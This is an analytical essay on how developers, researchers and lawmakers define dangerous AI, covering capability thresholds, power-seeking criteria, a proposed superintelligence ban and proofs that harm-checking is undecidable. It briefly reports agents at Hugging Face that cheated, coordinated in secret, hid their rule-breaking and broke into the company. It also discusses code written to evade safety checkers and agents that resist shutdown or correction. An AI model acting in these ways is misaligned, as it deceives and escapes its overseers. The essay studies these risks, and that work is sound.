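Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on automated research differ considerably. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not the speed test in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic measures progress in overall capabilities against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, while OpenAI measures the time between two model generations.

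Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because it partly depends on how people use a system. The same model could be below the threshold as a customer-service chatbot and above it once the company lets it help train its successor. Anthropic's table therefore uses the term "capability or usage threshold". This is probably more accurate than a pure capability test, since an AI system can't sabotage anything important that it can't access. But it also means that nobody can classify a model without knowing where it will be deployed.

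The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One, for harmful manipulation, covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework's tracked risks in April 2025 because it didn't fit that framework's criteria. A model exceptionally good at manipulating voters might therefore cross a threshold under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's, which has no threshold for persuasion.

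OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability explain some of these omissions. The capability must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be measurable, and the outcome must be one that people couldn't have achieved with earlier tools. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A recommendation feed that slowly made millions of teenagers unhappier would probably fail this last condition, however large the total harm. OpenAI's severity threshold is also far above the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's SB 53. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for harms such as existential threats, and deals with the statutory definition separately.

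Developers can set a capability threshold without having a fixed test for it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy linked defined capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks developers for strong arguments that their models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic had already found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out its earlier threshold for automated AI research with confidence, and complained that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Ruling out a threshold would be even harder for independent reviewers if they had neither a fixed test nor full access to the model.

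### Systems with general power

A list of dangerous capabilities omits any that its compilers didn't think of. Some writers therefore define dangerous systems by their general ability to get things done in a world that includes people.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. And they are strategically aware, meaning those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

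Carlsmith's concept excludes many impressive programs. A chess engine makes plans and beats every human, but skill at chess gives it no power over anyone, and it has no model of the world beyond the board. A protein-design tool may outperform the best biologists without pursuing objectives in the wider world. A drone that hunts tanks is also excluded, unless it is much more intelligent than that task requires. The concept is meant for arguments about AI systems that might seek power, so leaving out most weapons is not a flaw.

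General-purpose agents come much closer. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the Hugging Face agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This suggests at least some grasp of who could stop them. It does not show that they represented the consequences of holding power over people, and Carlsmith's phrase "reasonably accurate" leaves room to argue about how much awareness is enough.

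*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, may be poorly suited to identifying the riskiest systems. The concept ignores how other agents can change what a system can do and how it behaves. The paper instead proposes "power-intelligence", a formal measure of an agent's capacity to influence a "resemblance class" of environments that contain several agents, roughly a family of similar situations rather than one test.

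On this account, a system with high power-intelligence is dangerous only if its relations with other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. The paper considers competition, dependence and complementarity, among other relations. Suppose two equally powerful agents manage electricity for data centres. One needs human engineers to keep its hardware running, so harming them would interfere with its task. The other has robots for repairs and competes with a nearby town for power. The second would be dangerous and the first might not be, though a tester who examined only their software could find them identical.

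This improves on a list of skills because it explains why a powerful system might do harm even if nobody built it to. It also covers harm to bystanders. Hugging Face was not really a rival of the agents that attacked it, but they broke in to find answers that would help them complete an assignment. Regulators would find this difficult to apply because relations between agents change. A supplier can become a competitor within a week, so a licence that depended on those relations would need constant review.

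### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought forward a bill that would turn a definition by general power into a prohibition, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It has not become law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, give two alternative definitions of artificial superintelligence:

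- An AI system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or which "can easily be modified" to reach that level.
- An AI system capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government or weakening it from within.

The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Sanders' office mentioned "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. The summary gives unauthorised cyberattacks as another example. According to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such capabilities. Advanced AI development in general would stop until that agency had rules in place.

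These examples blur the distinction between capability and propensity. Breaking into a computer takes the same skill whether or not the owner has given permission, so no one can remove the capability for *unauthorised* attacks without also removing it for authorised ones. Developers can try to change the tendency to attack without permission. If the agency insisted on removing the skill itself, defenders would lose a tool they use to find flaws. Similarly, a model that understands computers and has enough access to one can probably interfere with shutdown commands, even if it never does.

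The first definition is much broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Sanders' office described the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence", but the summary requires only that a system match human performance. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert in each field, or how many tasks count as a broad range. If the standard is an average adult, many existing models arguably qualify. The words "can easily be modified" extend the definition to a weaker model that would reach this level with a few added tools. Applying the definition therefore involves all the difficulties of elicitation, and the penalties include prison.

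OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" on the day the sponsors announced the bill (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If the slogan is accurate, Astra very probably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and that criticism looks correct based on the summary's wording.

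The sponsors' case for the bill suggests that some of today's AI ought to be covered. Casar argued that in four years the industry had gone from the first ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and the announcement cited the Hugging Face attack. According to the summary, the agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but only the removal of dangerous capabilities from others. This is a reasonable defence of covering models that break into companies. It is a weaker defence of covering a model that writes, translates and does accounts as well as a person and has never resisted anyone's control, which the first definition could cover because it requires no dangerous trait.

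Dropping "match or" and specifying the best human experts would make the definition fit its term better. It would also make the ban apply later, perhaps too late in the view of sponsors who believe nobody could control such a system once it existed.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. This would regulate an activity, as Casey and Lemley would prefer. Developers' thresholds for automated research already apply to similar activity. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the work AI must do for the ban to apply. Axios reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training.

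## Whether a program's capacity for harm can be computed

Developers and regulators find out what an AI system can do mostly by testing it. They could skip much of that work if they had a program that read any other program's code and always reported correctly whether running that code would harm someone. A short proof shows that nobody can write such a program, but people often draw conclusions from the proof that don't follow.

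### Asimov's First Law as a planning constraint

In Isaac Asimov's stories, the First Law forbids robots to injure humans or let them come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, turned part of this rule into constraints on a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions to achieve a goal. They worried about agents that carry out orders destructively, such as a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy road.

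They defined two kinds of constraint. In both, C is a condition that someone wants to protect, W₀ is the state of the world when the agent gets its orders, and W₁ to Wₙ are the states after each of its n actions.

- dont-disturb(C) means that if C is true in W₀, it is also true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- restore(C) means that if C is true in W₀, it is also true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

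Suppose a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the condition C, checked for each file separately, is that the file is on the disk or on a backup tape. Deleting a paper draft that has no backup would make C false for that draft, so under dont-disturb the planner has to copy the draft to tape first or free the space another way. If it can do neither, it refuses the order. Under a restore constraint, which is weaker, an agent that searches old mail may decompress the files as long as it compresses them again afterwards, but a direct order to leave them decompressed takes priority.

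Neither constraint defines harm, so someone has to list every condition worth protecting, and the agent is free to violate any unlisted condition. Both constraints use the world at the start as their baseline, so the nurse who withholds a cure would violate neither. They also don't protect a file that someone creates while the agent is working, because C wasn't true of it in W₀. Weld and Etzioni avoid this last problem by assuming that only the agent changes the world. They also assume that the agent has complete information and that its actions have entirely predictable effects.

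They leave the second half of Asimov's law, about inaction, mostly open. An agent with a duty to prevent harm might reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. They also don't settle how much of a resource an agent may use up, or how to weigh one harm against another.

These restrictions make each check fast. The time it takes grows with the number of effects an action has, multiplied by the length of the constraint. But Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner as a whole may search forever without finding a safe plan.

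### A harm-checker would solve the halting problem

The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish, which is called halting, or run forever. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day or never.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose there were such a program, called Halts. We could then write another program, Contrary, that takes a program's code and uses Halts to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. If Halts returns yes, Contrary loops forever, and if Halts returns no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Halts returns, so Halts is wrong about this case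 and can't exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derive their result about harm from Turing's:

1. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, carries out an operation that definitely harms people.
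3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise harms nobody, because it never reaches the harmful operation.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

The argument doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm. It also barely depends on superintelligence, since HaltHarm needs only two instructions besides the code for T and for the harmful operation. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to machine ethics. It also pointed out that Turing's result doesn't prevent a program from giving correct answers for some inputs.

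Safety is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A proof would show that this program is safe, but it wouldn't provide a way to check all the others.

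### Rice's theorem

The same difficulty affects many questions besides harm. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to "harm humans" and also to "display superintelligence", and suggest that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. But they state the theorem too broadly because they leave out the word "semantic". For example, having at most 100 states is a non-trivial property of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer), yet anyone can check it by counting the states. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,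 Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that properties of this kind can be checked.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to many legal definitions, because they depend on non-semantic properties. Under California's law, a model is a "frontier model" only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, which is a fact about the model's history. Whether engineers designed a weapon to be lethal is also a fact about its history. The theorem is relevant to definitions based on what a system can do, such as the Geneva wording "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", if the checker has to handle all possible software.

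The theorem is about programs that turn an input into an output, but *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also applies it to AI agents, which interact with their surroundings. It treats the task and any random events as the input, and the whole history of the agent's interaction as the output. This assumes that a program can simulate the environment too.

### Limits of the proof

The proof assumes an operation that definitely harms people, and it works regardless of why the operation is harmful. Pérez-Acle is explicit about this in a similar proof, where the forbidden operation is a specified event and "not a model of harm". The theorem therefore limits our ability to check whether a program can cause harm, even when harm is precisely defined. Halting is also undecidable, despite having an exact definition. Turing's theorem can't be used to argue that harm-capable AI has no precise definition,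 because the proof needs one to get started.

The conclusion about containment is also weaker than the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A locked box that never lets the machine act prevents all the harm it might do by acting, but it doesn't count as containment under this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. Their proof shows only that no strategy can always block harmful actions while allowing all harmless ones. They also discuss total isolation, but object that we would lose the machine's benefits.

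*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. They may be unpredictable in many respects, but not in all. For example, a computer that can run any program will never send an email if it has no network connection.

Before the journal published the proof, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) objected that it worked "only for arbitrary programs". A checker for a restricted class of programs may well be possible. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, and mention that engineers already verify train-scheduling software this way. They doubt that it helps with superintelligence, because a superintelligence would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. Their doubt about its usefulness is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

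A cautious checker can also avoid the problem by refusing any program it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the verifier in eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that we must accept at least a small error rate when we decide whether a machine is harmful, but the only errors a cautious checker makes are rejections of safe programs.

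A checker that never approves an unsafe program will always reject some safe ones. Suppose a program searches for proof that the checker has approved it, and does something forbidden if it finds any. If the checker approved this program, the program would find the proof and be unsafe. The checker therefore can't approve it, so the program never finds a proof and is safe. According to Pérez-Acle, the smallest safe program that a checker fails to approve is at most slightly longer than the checker's own code. This limitation may matter little in ordinary cases. In a test of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, cautious methods classified 98.2% as safe or unsafe and were never wrong.

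Whether a program does something forbidden within its first T steps is also decidable, because one can run it in isolation for T steps and check. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. If one were, a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what was predicted within the T steps, making the prediction wrong.

Programs like these seem to be rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. This is encouraging for accidental bugs, but much less so for code from an AI system that has learned to get past checkers, because the system might deliberately write code that delays the forbidden step.

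Pérez-Acle also shows that, when rules have no time limit, prohibitions and duties differ in how far they can be checked. If the rule is "never do X", watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no checker can confirm every program that complies. If the rule is "eventually answer every request", no checker can confirm every compliant program, and none can confirm every violation, because a program that hasn't answered may still do so later. Asimov's clause about inaction is a duty of this kind, so it is harder to check than his ban on injuring people. A deadline would help here too, because watching could then expose any failure to meet it.

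### Systems designed to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem and want developers to build AI systems it doesn't cover. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so one could in principle run the network on each and have a "judge" function decide whether every output is acceptable.

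That makes the question decidable but not easy. Ten characters of text at eight bits each give 2⁸⁰ inputs, or about 10²⁴, which Melo and colleagues suggest as a tractable limit. Testing every thousand-character input would take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ runs. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter that runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default.

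The guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop. A language model that writes one reply will stop if the reply has a maximum length. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly until the task is done, which may never happen, and a judge that checks one reply at a time might miss a harm spread over several. Melo and colleagues would limit the total number of steps or design the agent so that it always reaches a final state. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system safe, since a program can open the wrong valve and then halt, and that in practice the main difficulty is defining the judge.

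Gumbau Mezquita replies that this only makes individual systems checkable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is an obstacle to any guarantee that covers finite systems of every size, because it implies that no program can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. The reply is correct, but a regulator who licenses one system at a time doesn't need such a guarantee.

His second objection is more serious, because it concerns systems that rewrite themselves. No program can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can keep an automatic certificate of safety. That seems too strong, because if a system can rewrite everything except an outer filter that blocks a certain command, a certificate about that command stays valid whatever else changes.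 Gumbau Mezquita would say the filter makes the system less general, but users might hardly notice the difference.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever resist correction or shutdown. Nayebi doubts that people will restrict the kinds of agent they build, and recommends statistical guarantees together with detection and response. Nayebi also says the check becomes feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps. However, the check must establish that the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero, and random trials alone can't do that. An agent that misbehaves only when a hundred coin tosses all come up heads would pass practically any number of trials.

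### Undefined, undecidable or out of reach

People who say that nobody can compute whether an AI system is harmful may mean any of three things, each needing a different remedy.

They may mean that harm has no agreed definition. The causal definitions of harm, for instance, need a baseline that lawmakers, courts or the people affected have to choose.

The claim that harm can't be computed may mean that harm has a definition, but no program can apply it correctly to all code. If harm means sending the command that closes a particular relief valve at a gas plant, the definition is exact, but the halting problem still applies, and a faster computer won't help. The plant's owners can limit themselves to code of a kind they know how to check, set a time limit, or accept a checker that rejects some safe programs.

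Or they may mean that the answer is computable in principle but would take too much computation to obtain, or that the necessary measurements are missing. Most worries about real AI systems are probably of this kind, because every real computer has finite memory. Examples include Melo and colleagues' neural network and the 40,000 candidate molecules from the drug-discovery experiment, since only laboratory work could show which molecules are toxic. More computing power and better experiments help with this difficulty.

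A single rule can involve all three. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers systems capable of "the disempowerment of humanity", which the sponsors illustrate with examples but don't define. Even with an exact definition, no algorithm could determine for every program whether it would *ever* do this. If the definition added "within ten years", an algorithm could in principle answer the question, but regulators would need to simulate the world over those ten years.
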